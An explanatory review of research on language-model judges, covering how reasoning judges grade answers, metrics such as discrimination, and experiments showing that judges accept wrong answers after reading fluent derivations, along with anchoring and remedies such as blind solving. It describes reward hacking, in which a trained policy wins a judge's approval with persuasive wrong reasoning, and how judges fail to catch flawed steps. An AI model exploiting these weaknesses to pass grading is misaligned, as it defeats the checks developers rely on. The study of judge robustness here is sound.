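# When AI judges that reason adopt the flawed arguments of the answers they grade

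## How language models grade answers, and why long reasoning might help or hurt

A large language model writes text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, and each token depends on all the text before it. Human graders are slow, expensive and inconsistent at assessing this text, so developers now leave much of the grading to other language models, called *judges*, in a practice known as "LLM-as-a-judge". Many judges now reason at length before giving a verdict, much as the models they grade reason before answering. This reasoning could make a judge harder or easier to fool with a confident, well-organized wrong answer, and there are good reasons to expect either effect.

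### What a judge reads and returns

The *response* is the text that the judge grades, usually some reasoning followed by a final answer. Its *derivation* is the steps that lead to that answer. Suppose the question is what a $100 jacket costs after a shop reduces it by 20% and then takes another 10% off the reduced price. In one response, the derivation is that 20 + 10 = 30, so the shop has taken off 30%, and the final answer is $70. The correct answer is $72.

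To have this response graded, a developer writes a prompt, the text the judge starts from. According to *JudgeStealer* (Sun, Lin and colleagues, 2026), the prompt typically contains the question, one or more responses, the grading criteria and sometimes a *reference answer*, a known correct answer for comparison. The judge returns a score or a yes or no for a single response, a preference or possibly a tie for two, and a ranking for a longer list.

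*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) contains a typical prompt for grading a single response. The judge must write a step-by-step analysis, then rate the response from 1 to 10 for helpfulness, accuracy and clarity. A widely copied prompt for comparing two responses comes from MT-Bench, a test of chat models, and the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) reprints it. The judge must be impartial, ignore the order and length of the responses, explain its comparison briefly and finish with a letter that indicates the winner or a tie.

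The yes-or-no judge is the simplest to reason about. In *How Long Reasoning Chains Influence LLMs' Judgment of Answer Factuality*, Tu, Ni and Bi (2026) write its verdict as a function J(*q*, *a*) of the question *q* and the final answer *a*, equal to 1 if the judge accepts and 0 if it rejects. A judge that also sees the derivation *r* computes J(*q*, *a*, *r*). In the jacket example, the first judge sees only the final answer, "$70", while the second also sees the addition that led to it.

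In *reference-based judging*, the prompt includes a reference answer. With $72 as the reference, the judge can grade the jacket response by comparing two numbers. *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges* (2025) describes the reference as a target for correctness that also discourages the judge from favouring long-winded responses, and *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* recommends using one for factual questions on which the judge's own knowledge may be unreliable. In *reference-free judging*, which Zhou (2026) defines in *More Convincing, Not More Correct* as judging from the question and the answer alone, the judge must work out on its own whether $70 is right. The judge is most open to persuasion here, because nothing in the prompt contradicts the response.

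### Where the verdicts go

Developers use judges to score models on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test questions, and to filter outputs, keeping the good ones and discarding the bad. *JURIST* (2026) presents a filtering judge, which picks the program to keep from several that a model wrote for the same task. A judge's mistake makes a benchmark score less accurate or lets a bad output through. When developers train a model on a judge's grades, a mistake can also change how that model behaves.

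The training method is *reinforcement learning*. *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) explains that if a function gives high rewards to responses most people would like, a developer can train a model to write responses that earn higher rewards. The model being trained is called the *policy*. In each round, the policy writes responses to a question, the judge scores them, and the training algorithm adjusts the policy's parameters to make high-scoring responses more probable, so over many rounds the policy shifts towards writing whatever the judge scores highly.

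A judge whose verdicts serve as the reward also goes by the name *reward model*. In an older and narrower sense, a reward model is a network that outputs a bare number R, with no explanation. Its developers fit it to pairs of responses in which people have marked the better one, using the formula

P(response 1 beats response 0) = σ(R₁ − R₀), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ).

If the two scores are equal, a person is equally likely to prefer either response, and if response 1 leads by 2 points, the chance that a person prefers it is about 88%. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) uses "LLM-judge" for both kinds of judge. The shared term is convenient because the policy receives a number either way.

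Developers do not always need a judge. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) also considers rewards from fixed rules, such as a check that the final answer matches a known one. But such a rule needs the known answer, and it can reject a correct answer written in an unexpected form. A judge handles varied answers better and can work with or without a reference answer. *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025) includes both arrangements. In one, the judge rates the response from 1 to 10 without a reference, and in the other it compares the response with a reference before rating it. In both, the training algorithm uses the rating, rescaled from 0 to 1, as the reward. However, according to *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026), no reward is both reference-free and trustworthy.

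Suppose the policy writes four responses to the jacket question, two ending in the correct answer, $72, and two in $70. Suppose also that it is trained with GRPO, a common method that compares each response's reward with the average of the four. If the judge accepts only the $72 responses, training makes them more probable and the $70 responses less probable. If it accepts all four, every reward equals the average and the policy learns nothing from the question. If it accepts both $70 responses because their addition looks tidy, but rejects both $72 responses because they skip a step, training moves the policy towards the wrong answer.

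*Reward hacking* occurs when a policy earns higher scores from its judge without getting better at the task. *AutoRule* (2025) attributes it to the policy learning to exploit peculiarities of the reward model. The policy need not intend this, because the training algorithm reinforces whatever scores well, including a wrong derivation that persuades the judge.

### Counting a judge's mistakes

A yes-or-no judge can accept a wrong answer or reject a correct one, and a single accuracy figure counts both errors together. The following invented counts are for a judge that graded 200 responses, of which 160 were correct.

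| | Judge accepts | Judge rejects | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct responses | 152 | 8 | 160 |
| Wrong responses | 24 | 16 | 40 |

The *true-positive rate* is the share of correct responses that the judge accepts, here 152/160, or 95%. The *false-positive rate* is the share of wrong responses that the judge accepts, here 24/40, or 60%. *Discrimination* is the true-positive rate minus the false-positive rate, here 35 percentage points. A perfect judge scores 100 points, and a judge that tosses a coin scores about 0.

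The judge in the table is right in 168 of 200 cases, or 84%. A judge that accepted every response without reading it would be right in 80%, because most of these responses are correct, but its discrimination would be zero. For this reason, *Balanced Accuracy* (Collot, Fraser and colleagues, 2025) argues for using discrimination, known in statistics as Youden's J, to evaluate judges. It also shows that when a judge compares two models, the measured gap is the true gap multiplied by the judge's discrimination. If one model answers 50% of questions correctly and another 70%, the judge in the table passes 77.5% of the first model's responses and 84.5% of the second's. The gap shrinks from 20 points to 7, and both models look better than they are.

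The false-positive rate is the most relevant measure of persuasion, but it isn't enough on its own. A judge that rejects every response has a false-positive rate of zero, so a lower rate is an improvement only if the judge still accepts correct responses.

### How developers make a reasoning judge

A *reasoning judge* writes out a chain of thought before its verdict. The easiest way to get one is by prompting, and the MT-Bench prompt already did this in a small way by including an instruction to explain first. Many current models need no such instruction, because their developers have trained them to reason before every answer. A judge's *thinking budget* is the number of tokens it may write before it must give its verdict. *SLMJury* (Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava, 2026) uses budgets of 10 tokens, enough for a one-word verdict, and 8,192 tokens, enough for several pages of working. Models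 that always reason first cannot use the smaller budget, because they use up all ten tokens before they reach a verdict.

A second way is to train the judge to imitate a stronger model. Liu and colleagues have a strong model grade a large set of responses, then train smaller models to reproduce both its reasoning and its scores. They then train the judge itself further with reinforcement learning. Scores run from 0 to 9, and the judge's reward is 1 − (its score − the strong model's score)²/81. If the strong model gave a 7, the judge gets a reward of 1 for a 7 and about 0.89 for a 4. Output without a valid score gets −1.

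Reinforcement learning can also provide most of a judge's training without a stronger judge's reasoning to copy, if the right verdicts are available. Whitehouse, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *J1*, construct pairs of responses in which they know the better one in advance. For mathematics, the worse response is one that misses the known answer. For ordinary requests, they ask a model to answer a garbled version of the request and use that answer as the worse response to the original. The judge earns 1 for picking the better response and 0 otherwise. In a stricter version, it must pick correctly in both orders of presentation to earn the 1. *JURIST* obtains its verdicts by running each candidate program against tests.

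Both schemes reward the judge based on its verdict, so they reinforce any chain of thought that tends to end in the right verdict, even if the reasoning is unsound. If the right answers in the training pairs tend to be better argued, a judge could learn to choose answers by the quality of their arguments.

### What more reasoning could do

Long reasoning might help because it lets a judge do more than react to how a response looks, which is about all it can do with ten tokens. With thousands, it can solve the problem itself and use its solution as a reference answer when none was supplied. Whitehouse and colleagues describe their trained judges as setting out criteria, writing their own reference answers and re-examining whether the response is correct. The derivation in the response can also help, because a step such as "20 + 10 = 30" shows a careful reader the mistake, while a bare "$70"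 gives no clue to where it came from. Tu and colleagues compare such a judge to a human expert, who treats an explanation as evidence to scrutinise. Liu and colleagues provide some support for this hope, finding that models generally agree better with a stronger judge when they reason first.

Long reasoning might hurt because every token of a judge's chain of thought depends on the prompt, which contains the response, and on what the judge has already written. Once the judge has written "the total discount is 30%", its next step can use that claim as a premise, even though the judge was supposed to test it. Tu and colleagues compare this to how people with little expertise may find a fluent but wrong explanation persuasive. Laddha and colleagues suggest that each extra token of reasoning is another opportunity to steer the judge. They are referring to instructions that give the judge a persona,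 but a derivation in the prompt might steer it in much the same way.

Two invented judges grade the jacket response. The first retraces the response's steps: it adds the 20% and 10% discounts to get 30%, calculates that 30% of $100 is $30, subtracts to get $70, and accepts the answer. Its arithmetic is correct, but in repeating the addition it also adopts the response's mistaken assumption that both percentages apply to the original $100. Longer reasoning would not necessarily help. The judge could go on to check that 70 + 30 = 100, find that this is also true, and become more confident in the wrong answer.

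The second judge starts from the question and computes 100 × 0.8 × 0.9 = 72, so it rejects the response's answer of 70. It can also find the error, which is that the response took $10 off for the second discount instead of 10% of $80, or $8.

*An Enigma of Artificial Reason* (Sun, Yeo and colleagues, 2026) calls retracing the response "Step Tracing" and solving the problem first, then comparing, "Independent Solving". Independent Solving is not always better. A judge that makes the addition mistake itself will accept $70 and reject a correct $72. A judge that compares only final answers will also pass a response that reaches $72 through invalid reasoning, which matters if the grade is supposed to cover the reasoning. Step Tracing can also work, since a judge that stopped at the second discount to ask "10% of what?" would find the error without solving the problem from scratch.

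A single chain of thought can also contain both. A judge might first compute the correct answer, $72, but then look back at the response's $70, reason further until it finds a reading of the question in which the two discounts simply add up, and wrongly accept the response.

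## How showing a judge the reasoning behind a wrong answer changes its verdict

Tu and colleagues tested whether derivations sway a judge's verdict by having ten judges grade the same final answers twice, once without the derivations, J(*q*, *a*), and once with them, J(*q*, *a*, *r*). The question and answer stayed the same, so apart from a sentence in the prompt explaining which part was the reasoning, only the derivation *r* could shift the verdicts systematically.

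### The same answers with and without their derivations

The experiment used 500 questions from each of four test sets. Natural Questions asks for single facts, and HotpotQA asks for answers that combine several facts. GSM8K contains school-level word problems, and MATH-500 contains harder competition problems. A model called the generator reasoned about each question and then gave a short final answer. A separate model checked the final answer against the known answer. In the main experiment, the generator was Qwen3-8B, a small open model from Alibaba.

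The judges were three sizes of Qwen3, two Llama models from Meta, two GLM-4 models from Zhipu AI, DeepSeek-V3.1, OpenAI's GPT-4o and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. Tu and colleagues call the last three strong, because of their size and accuracy on factual questions, and the other seven weak. All ten date from 2024 or 2025, so "strong" does not mean comparable to the best models of late 2026. Each judge had to reply with a single word, "certain" if it was sure the answer was correct and "uncertain" otherwise. The experiment therefore measures the effect of reading reasoning, without letting the judge write any of its own.

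Qwen3-8B answered 23.2% of the Natural Questions sample correctly. When the same model judged its answers, it marked 57.8% as correct without the derivations and 88.0% with them.

A pass rate counts every answer the judge accepts, right or wrong. To separate them, the paper reports "overconfidence", which it defines as the share of wrong answers that the judge accepts. However, the published figures only add up if they are shares of *all* answers. For Qwen3-8B without derivations, the 38.2% wrongly accepted and the 19.6% rightly accepted add up to the pass rate of 57.8%. Since 76.8% of the answers were wrong, the false-positive rate is 38.2/76.8, or about 50%. With derivations it is 65.8/76.8, or about 86%. These rates are calculated from the published figures, as are all the false-positive rates, true-positive rates and discrimination figures below for this experiment.

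Qwen3-8B also accepted more of the right answers when given the derivations, 96% instead of 84%. But its discrimination fell from 35 points to 10, so its verdicts were much less informative. All seven weak judges, including both GLM-4 models, accepted more wrong answers to Natural Questions when given the derivations.

Claude Sonnet 4.5, by contrast, became stricter with both right and wrong answers. Its false-positive rate on the same answers fell from 29% to 8%, and its true-positive rate fell from 91% to 56%. Its discrimination, the gap between the two rates, therefore fell from 62 points to 48. Its overall agreement with the known answers still rose from 75.8% to 84.0%, because most of the answers were wrong.

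Agreement with the known answers is also misleading on GSM8K, where it favours lenient judges. The generator got 94% of the answers right, so a judge that accepted everything would have scored 94%. When Qwen3-8B saw the derivations, its agreement rose from 75.2% to 94.6%, but it accepted 26 of the 30 wrong answers, up from 12 without them.

To remove this effect, Tu and colleagues also built a balanced set from MATH-500, with 70 right and 70 wrong answers. On this set, Qwen3-8B accepted 37 of the wrong answers without derivations and 59 with them. For Qwen3-14B, the count rose from 24 to 61. For GPT-4o, it rose by only 5, from 1 to 6.

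A derivation has much the same effect when the judge wrote it itself. In another test on Natural Questions, Qwen3-8B judged its own answers immediately after giving them and passed 61.4%. As an outside judge, it passed 61.7% with the derivations and 53.7% without them. Qwen3-14B behaved similarly. Qwen3-32B already passed 85% of its own answers without the derivations, and adding them made little difference.

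### Reasoning from a stronger model

The strong judges no longer looked fairly safe when DeepSeek-V3.1 wrote the answers and derivations. The table gives false-positive rates on Natural Questions for five judges that graded answers from both generators.

| Judge | Qwen3-8B's answers, derivation hidden | Qwen3-8B's answers, derivation shown | DeepSeek-V3.1's answers, derivation hidden | DeepSeek-V3.1's answers, derivation shown |
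|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 50% | 86% | 23% | 91% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 77% | 92% | 34% | 98% |
| GPT-4o | 30% | 29% | 17% | 87% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 45% | 23% | 18% | 94% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 29% | 8% | 12% | 63% |

The judges knew enough to separate most of DeepSeek-V3.1's right answers from its wrong ones, but reading the derivations stopped them from using that knowledge. Given only the final answers, GPT-4o accepted 94% of the right ones and 17% of the wrong ones. Given the derivations as well, it accepted 97% and 87%. Its discrimination fell from 77 points to 9, and Claude Sonnet 4.5's fell from 80 to 15. The results without derivations count against the explanation that DeepSeek-V3.1, as the better model, makes mistakes only on questions too obscure for the judges.

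Tu and colleagues suggest that DeepSeek-V3.1's derivations look highly plausible and well structured even when they lead to a wrong answer. They did not test this directly, for example by having one model rewrite another's derivations in its own style. Results from the other generators fit the idea only roughly. GPT-4o's false-positive rate fell by 2 points when it was given Qwen3-8B's derivations, but rose by 7 with Qwen3-14B's, 6 with Qwen3-32B's and 70 with DeepSeek-V3.1's. The rate did not rise smoothly with the generator's ability, so something particular to the way DeepSeek-V3.1 writes may also be involved.

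### How a false premise survives a step-by-step reading

In one Natural Questions item, the question is who the girl is in the video for Green Day's "21 Guns", and the known answer is Lisa Stelly. Qwen3-8B's derivation first places the song on *American Idiot* instead of *21st Century Breakdown*. It then supposes that the girl was a fan who took part in the shoot, names her as Amanda Kessel, adds that she was dating a friend of a band member, and gives that name as the final answer. Weak judges accepted the answer after reading this derivation.

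Tu and colleagues think that derivations like this one mislead weak judges because they can stay coherent after an early error. Suppose a judge checks whether each step of a derivation follows from the ones before it. If the first of *n* steps is false and the rest follow from it, the judge will correctly find that the other *n* − 1 steps follow. To catch the error, the judge has to know independently that the first step is false, because it has only the question to compare that step with.

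Logicians call an argument *valid* if its conclusion follows from its premises, and *sound* if its premises are also true. Step Tracing mainly tests for validity, and the jacket response passes from its second step onwards.

The Green Day derivation does not even reach this standard. The wrong album does not imply the wrong name, and nothing else in the text supports it. The details about the woman's friends only elaborate on the name. If weak judges accepted this derivation because it was coherent, it was coherent only in that its sentences stay on the subject and do not contradict each other.

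### Separating coherence from factual content

Tu and colleagues tried to measure how much judges rely on this kind of coherence. They took Qwen3-8B's derivations for Natural Questions and inserted four true but irrelevant statements, such as that the Earth orbits the Sun once every 365 days. They call this disrupting "fluency", though it is closer to interrupting the train of thought, since each statement reads well on its own. They then made some or all of the statements false, for example by changing 365 days to 100, to see whether factual errors mattered as well. The table shows the share of answers that four judges passed when the statements came at the start of the derivation.

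| Judge | Original derivation | Four true statements added | One of the four false | All of them false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 91.0% | 61.0% | 58.8% | 47.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 97.2% | 92.8% | 95.0% | 95.2% |
| GPT-4o | 48.6% | 18.4% | 13.4% | 23.4% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 24.4% | 1.0% | 1.0% | 0.0% |

For Qwen3-8B and GPT-4o, the true statements alone lowered the pass rate by about 30 points. Making one of them false lowered it by only another 2 to 5 points, and making more of them false had no consistent effect across judges. Llama-3.1-8B passed nearly everything regardless.

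The position of the statements mattered too. When the four true statements came at the end of the derivation, Qwen3-8B's pass rate was 86.0% and GPT-4o's was 39.2%, much closer to the original figures. Tu and colleagues compare this to a human reader, who may distrust a whole argument that starts badly but forgive one that goes wrong at the end. DeepSeek-V3.1, however, passed only 1.8% of the answers even when the statements came last.

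Judges with these low pass rates rejected many right answers, so the lower rates don't show that they had become more careful. In this sample, 44.8% of the answers were right, so a judge that passed only 18.4% must have rejected at least 59% of the right ones. DeepSeek-V3.1, which passed only 1%, rejected at least 98% of them. A remark about the Earth's orbit has no bearing on whether the final answer is right, so a judge following its instructions would have ignored it.

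The experiment shows that judges penalise text that is out of place. It is weaker evidence of how they treat false premises, because the false statements played no part in the argument. Still, the contrast with the Green Day example is suggestive, since judges penalised a response considerably for a true but off-topic sentence and did not penalise a false one that was on topic.

### Flaws that judges miss when they grade the reasoning itself

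The judges in these experiments only had to grade the final answer, so they may have noticed flaws in the reasoning but considered them unimportant. Other researchers have asked judges about the reasoning directly.

Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Toward robust LLM-based judges*, discuss *fallacy oversight*, in which a judge overlooks a mistake in the response. Their example is a response claiming that the square root of 36 is 7 because 7 × 7 = 36. Earlier work had called this a bias, but they class it as a *judgment error*, meaning that the judge lacks the knowledge or reasoning ability to estimate the response's quality correctly. They use "bias" for cases where the verdict changes systematically with something irrelevant to the task, such as length or tone, while the quality of the response stays the same.

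By this definition, rejecting an answer because of a stray remark about the Earth's orbit is a bias, while overlooking the wrong Green Day album is an error. Zhou and colleagues designed their benchmark to measure biases, and it counts only cases that the judge originally got right, so a good score isn't evidence that a judge notices false steps.

#### Rationales that are wrong on purpose

In *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs*, Mancoridis and Hitzig (2026) had ten models write flawed explanations and then judge them. In one test, they asked a model to answer a question correctly but justify the answer with wrong reasoning, without hinting at the flaw. They then asked the same model, in a new prompt, whether the text combined a correct answer with incorrect or misleading reasoning. The questions came from five benchmarks covering general reasoning, medicine, finance and professional work.

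When the answer was right but the explanation was wrong, the models recognised the flaw in 79% of cases on average. When both were wrong, they recognised this in 90%, possibly because a wrong answer gives the judge a second chance to detect a problem, while a right answer makes bad reasoning look better. The models differed widely on right answers with flawed explanations. GPT-4o recognised all of its own flawed explanations, while GPT-5 recognised only 47%, about the rate expected from a coin toss.

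The models did worst when the explanation was incomplete. They had to give the correct answer with reasoning that lacked a key step, and they later identified the gap in only 46% of cases. Each model judged its own explanations, so some of these misses may mean that it had failed to write a flawed explanation, not that it overlooked a flaw. The prompt's own example has this problem. It asks which of 9, 10, 11 and 12 is prime and answers that 11 is the only one not divisible by 2 or 3. Mancoridis and Hitzig regard this as incomplete because it does not rule out other divisors, but given that one of the options is prime, eliminating the other three is enough.

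The tests also share a weakness, which is that the expected reply is always "yes". A model that tends to agree with whatever a prompt proposes would score highly without examining anything, and Mancoridis and Hitzig acknowledge that they cannot fully separate this tendency from real recognition. The true detection rates could therefore be lower than 79% and 90%.

The "dilemma" in the title concerns models whose writing and judging do agree. Across twelve tests, including these, the more self-consistent models were also more likely to repeat physician-validated medical mistakes, even after allowing for their medical knowledge. The pattern held only between models; a single model's consistency on a concept did not predict its mistakes on that concept. This is only a correlation across a small number of models, but it is a reason to be careful about treating a model's approval of its own answer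 as an independent check.

#### Altered and missing steps

Mittal and Arike (2026), in *C2-Faith*, inserted errors at known places, which avoids doubt about whether the text is flawed. They started with 450 mathematics solutions in which human annotators had approved every step. A language model rewrote one middle step in each solution so that it sounded plausible but no longer followed, for example by turning "add 19*x*" into "subtract 19*x*". Three judges then saw the steps up to the altered one and had to say whether it followed.

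| Judge | Altered steps accepted | Sound steps accepted | Discrimination |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 17.3% | 88.6% | 71 points |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 5.3% | 70.4% | 65 points |
| o4-mini | 8.0% | 89.6% | 82 points |

These judges did much better than Tu and colleagues' weak judges, but they had an easier task because the prompt pointed them to the step to check. When they had to search a whole solution, they reported an error in 88% to 94% of the altered ones but identified the altered step in only 56% to 68%. They also reported errors in 40% to 55% of the solutions that had none. Even these results may overstate the judges' ability. Mittal and Arike left the later steps unchanged, so the altered step clashes with what comes after it. In a naturally wrong derivation, later steps usually build on the mistake, so there is no such clash.

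The judges were also poor at detecting missing steps. In another test, Mittal and Arike deleted up to 70% of the steps from the middle of each solution and asked the judges to score its completeness from 0 to 4. With 70% deleted, the average scores were still between 2.9 and 3.3. The reference score was 2.2, but it came from GPT-4.1, which was shown the deleted steps, rather than from people.

o4-mini, OpenAI's small reasoning model, also wrote explanations of its verdicts, and these give a rare view of how a judge talks itself into accepting a bad step. When it caught the error, it used phrases such as "does not follow" and "contradicts prior context". When it missed the error, it wrote that the step "directly follows" or began with "yes, having established...". This second phrase treats the earlier text as settled and asks only whether the new step fits it. The steps that slipped through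 contained fewer mathematical symbols and more procedural words such as "let", "cancel" and "substitute". A changed number or sign gives a judge something definite to check, while a reworded sentence can sound right without being right.

These phrases are limited evidence of careless checking. The comparison is between errors that o4-mini caught and errors that it missed, but a judge presumably also writes "directly follows" when it accepts a correct step. To show that the phrases indicate carelessness, one would have to compare mistaken acceptances with correct ones.

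#### Premises that the judge supplies

A judge can also overlook a gap because it fills the gap itself. In *LogicGraph*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had models prove stated conclusions in logic puzzles written in ordinary language. They checked the proofs by translating each step into formal logic and running Prover9, a program that determines whether a statement follows from others.

One proof by the model QwQ-32B contains a step of the form "*A* and *B*, therefore *C*". This step requires the rule "if *A* and *B*, then *C*", which the puzzle includes but the proof does not cite. Prover9 rejected the step, but the language model judges accepted it. Wu and colleagues conclude that judges tend to reward plausibility and may supply a missing premise from the context or from their own knowledge.

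Supplying the missing rule did no harm here if the judges only had to decide whether *C* is true, because the rule was available. It is a problem when the grade is supposed to cover the proof, and it would be a much bigger one if the missing premise were false. A judge that silently adds "percentage discounts can be added together" to the jacket response would find nothing wrong with "20 + 10 = 30".

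Wu and colleagues give one worked example of this and do not report how often it happens. They also give an example of the opposite mistake, in which a judge rejected a valid step because the step combined several inferences. Their overall comparison with human annotators, who were four of the paper's co-authors, counts both kinds of mistake. The best language-model judge agreed with the annotators on 84% of proofs, even with a reference, while the method that uses Prover9 agreed on 95% without one.

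### What a judge can gain from a visible derivation

Hiding derivations from judges would remove this source of persuasion, but it would also throw away evidence. In terms of probability, a judge that reads a derivation *r* should update its opinion of the answer as follows:

odds that the answer is right, given *r* = odds before reading *r* × P(*r* | right answer) / P(*r* | wrong answer).

If a generator writes equally tidy derivations for its right and wrong answers, tidiness makes the final ratio equal to 1, and a sound judge should ignore it. Contradictions, false steps and signs that the generator is guessing are more common with wrong answers, so they should lower the odds that the answer is right.

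In another Natural Questions item, the question is when Toyota first came to the United States. The known answer is 1957, but Qwen3-8B answered 1958. The derivation switches between events and at one point includes a remark that some sources give 1957 for the first imports, evidence that is missing from the bare answer "1958". Tu and colleagues present this as a case where strong judges used the derivation to find the mistake.

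The wider results include some gains of this kind. When DeepSeek-V3.1 judged Qwen3-8B's answers to Natural Questions, its false-positive rate fell from 45% to 23% when it could see the derivations. It also rejected more right answers, but its discrimination still rose from 46 points to 52. It was the only one of the ten judges to improve by this measure on those answers. But on HotpotQA, the same judge's discrimination fell from 47 points to 25.

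Mathematics offers better examples of reasoning helping a judge. A judge that sees only a final number and may write only one word has little evidence unless it can solve the problem without writing out the steps. On DeepSeek-V3.1's answers to GSM8K, Claude Sonnet 4.5 accepted 57% of the right answers without the derivations and 88% with them. It also accepted 6 of the 22 wrong answers instead of 3, but the gap between its acceptance rates for right and wrong answers still rose from 44 percentage points to 61. The size of that gain is uncertain because there were so few wrong answers. On the balanced MATH-500 set, even Llama-3.1-8B improved, with its gap rising from 6 points to 27.

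Whether a change is an improvement can also depend on how the verdicts are used. When Claude Sonnet 4.5 became stricter with Qwen3-8B's factual answers, it rejected many right ones, but the share of accepted answers that were right rose from 49% to 69%. That might suit a developer who wants a small, more accurate set of answers, but not someone using the verdicts to compare two models, because discrimination fell.

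Tu and colleagues give a reason to expect such strictness to cause errors. Developers often train reasoning models on whether the final answer is right, not on the steps, so a model can reach a right answer through flawed reasoning. Good reasoning usually indicates a right answer, but bad reasoning is weaker evidence of a wrong one, so a judge that rejects every answer with a flawed derivation will reject some right ones.

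They also doubt that a judge that cannot tell whether an answer is right can reliably assess the reasoning behind it, since it would have to check several steps and the facts they depend on. This is plausible for factual questions, where a judge that does not know the album cannot correct it. But in mathematics, checking a single step can be much easier than solving the whole problem, as o4-mini's results on altered steps suggest. Knowing the answer is also not always enough to recognise faulty reasoning. Mancoridis and Hitzig kept only the multiple-choice questions that a model had answered correctly, and the models still failed to recognise some of the faulty explanations they themselves had written for those questions.

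## Why a judge accepts wrong answers to problems it can solve

A judge that cannot solve a problem has little basis for challenging a confident response. *No Free Labels* (2025) tested judges on conversational questions, including 160 new ones about business and finance with reference answers written by human experts. It found that a judge's ability to answer a question significantly affects how well it grades other answers to that question. But judges also accept wrong answers to problems that they solve correctly when they aren't shown a response.

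### GPT-4's arithmetic in 2023

Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023), in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, found that GPT-4, when used as a judge, could accept wrong answers to problems it was able to solve. In one example, a customer buys five books at $20, three at $30 and two at $45, for a total of $280. One response gave the total as $115 and the other as $295, both without any working. GPT-4 declared the second response correct, then wrote the sum as 100 + 90 + 90 = 295. When the researchers gave it only the question, it added the same three amounts and got 280.

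GPT-4 gave its verdict before it did the sum, so the sum could not have influenced the verdict. An obvious remedy is to make the judge solve the problem before grading. Zheng and colleagues tried two ways of doing this on ten mathematics questions. They showed the judge each pair of responses from two weaker models in both orders, which gave 20 verdicts per method.

With the ordinary prompt, GPT-4 called a wrong answer correct in 14 of the 20 verdicts. The number fell to 6 when the prompt told it to solve the problem step by step before comparing the responses. It fell to 3 when GPT-4 first solved the problem in a separate prompt that did not contain the responses, and the researchers pasted its solution into the judging prompt as a reference answer.

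The judge, GPT-4, wrote the reference answer itself, so the reference gave it no new knowledge. The main difference between the last two methods is whether GPT-4 could see the responses while solving the problem. A drop from 6 failures to 3 could easily be chance, but one of the failures shows what can go wrong when it sees them. The problem was to count the integers that satisfy |*x* + 5| < 10. The answer is 19, because the integers run from −14 to 4. One response found the right range but counted 20 integers. GPT-4 had been told to solve the problem independently, but it reproduced that response's solution almost word for word, including the miscount, and marked the response that said 19 as wrong. When GPT-4 solved the problem without seeing the responses, it counted 19.

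This pull of a shown answer on what the judge itself concludes is called *anchoring*.

### A ceiling on false positives

Zhou provides a way to detect anchoring. Suppose a judge writes down its own final answer to the question and accepts a response only if the two final answers match exactly. If the response is wrong, the judge can accept it only by having written the same wrong answer. So it cannot accept wrong responses more often than it gets those questions wrong:

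false-positive rate ≤ 1 − solving accuracy.

A judge that gets the jacket question wrong will still reject $70 if its own answer is $75, so the false-positive rate is usually well below the ceiling.

Zhou calls this the *independence bound*, although the argument so far does not need independence and applies to any answer the judge writes down, even a copied one. Independence matters when the ceiling is calculated from the judge's solo accuracy, which is easy to measure. If the response does not influence the judge's answer, the judge should be as accurate while grading as it is alone. A judge that exceeds this ceiling has therefore either let the response influence its answer or not followed the procedure.

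Zhou tested Qwen3-4B as a judge of wrong responses to GSM8K problems, using responses from a policy that had learned to win that judge's approval. Qwen3-4B solved 93% of the problems on its own, so inability to solve them would account for accepting at most 7% of the wrong responses. It accepted 71.9%, even though it was instructed to recompute the answer itself and reject when uncertain.

Strictly, the ceiling depends on the judge's accuracy on the questions the policy got wrong, which may be harder than average. But the policy got about 70% of the questions wrong, so even if all of the judge's own errors fell on those questions, the ceiling would rise only to about 10%.

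### Putting a number on the influence

The measured rate exceeds the ceiling by 0.719 − 0.07 = 0.649. Zhou converts this excess into an amount of information that leaks from the response into the judge's own answer. The measure is *mutual information*, which is how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. It is zero if the two are unrelated. Zhou's formula gives

mutual information ≥ 2 × 0.649² ≈ 0.84 nats.

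A nat is about 1.44 bits, so this is about 1.2 bits, slightly more than the answer to an evenly balanced yes-or-no question.

The proof compares the probability distribution over the judge's answers when the judge sees a particular response with a baseline distribution. On average, the excess is at most the distance *d* between the two. By Pinsker's inequality, a standard result, two distributions at distance *d* must diverge by at least 2*d*² nats.

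Zhou acknowledges that the 0.84 figure assumes the judge followed its instructions to solve the problem and then compare. The recompute judge returned only a score, so there is no direct record of its own answer.

The calculation also uses the wrong baseline. The proof uses the judge's average answer across wrong responses to the same question, but the calculation assumes this average is 93% accurate, which is the judge's accuracy when it works alone. If the judge adopted the wrong answer 71.9% of the time, it was right at most 28.1% of the time on those questions. For example, suppose every wrong response to the jacket question says $70 and the judge always copies it. The judge is completely anchored, but the mutual information is zero because neither answer varies.

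The calculation works if the baseline is the answers the judge gives without seeing the responses. The 0.84 nats is then a minimum for how far seeing the responses shifts the judge's answers, which is a different quantity from the mutual information. This shift is large, since each answer from the judge would multiply an observer's odds that the judge had seen the response by a geometric average of at least 2.3.

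### Committing first and solving blind

Zhou then tried two procedures that make the judge answer the question itself. In *commit-first judging*, the response stays in the prompt, but the judge must write "My answer:" and its own answer before comparing the two. In *blind solving*, the judge never sees the response. In both, the response passes only if its final answer matches the judge's.

| How Qwen3-4B judged | Response visible? | Questions | Wrong responses accepted |
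|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary scoring | Yes | 1,319 | 90.6% |
| Told to recompute | Yes | 128 | 71.9% |
| Commit-first | Yes | 128 | 1.2% |
| Blind solving | No | 1,319 | 1.0% |

Blind solving also accepted 97% of the correct responses, so its discrimination was 96 points. With ordinary scoring, the same model's discrimination on the same questions was 6 points. Commit-first judging also raised Llama-3.1-8B's discrimination from 8 points to 91.

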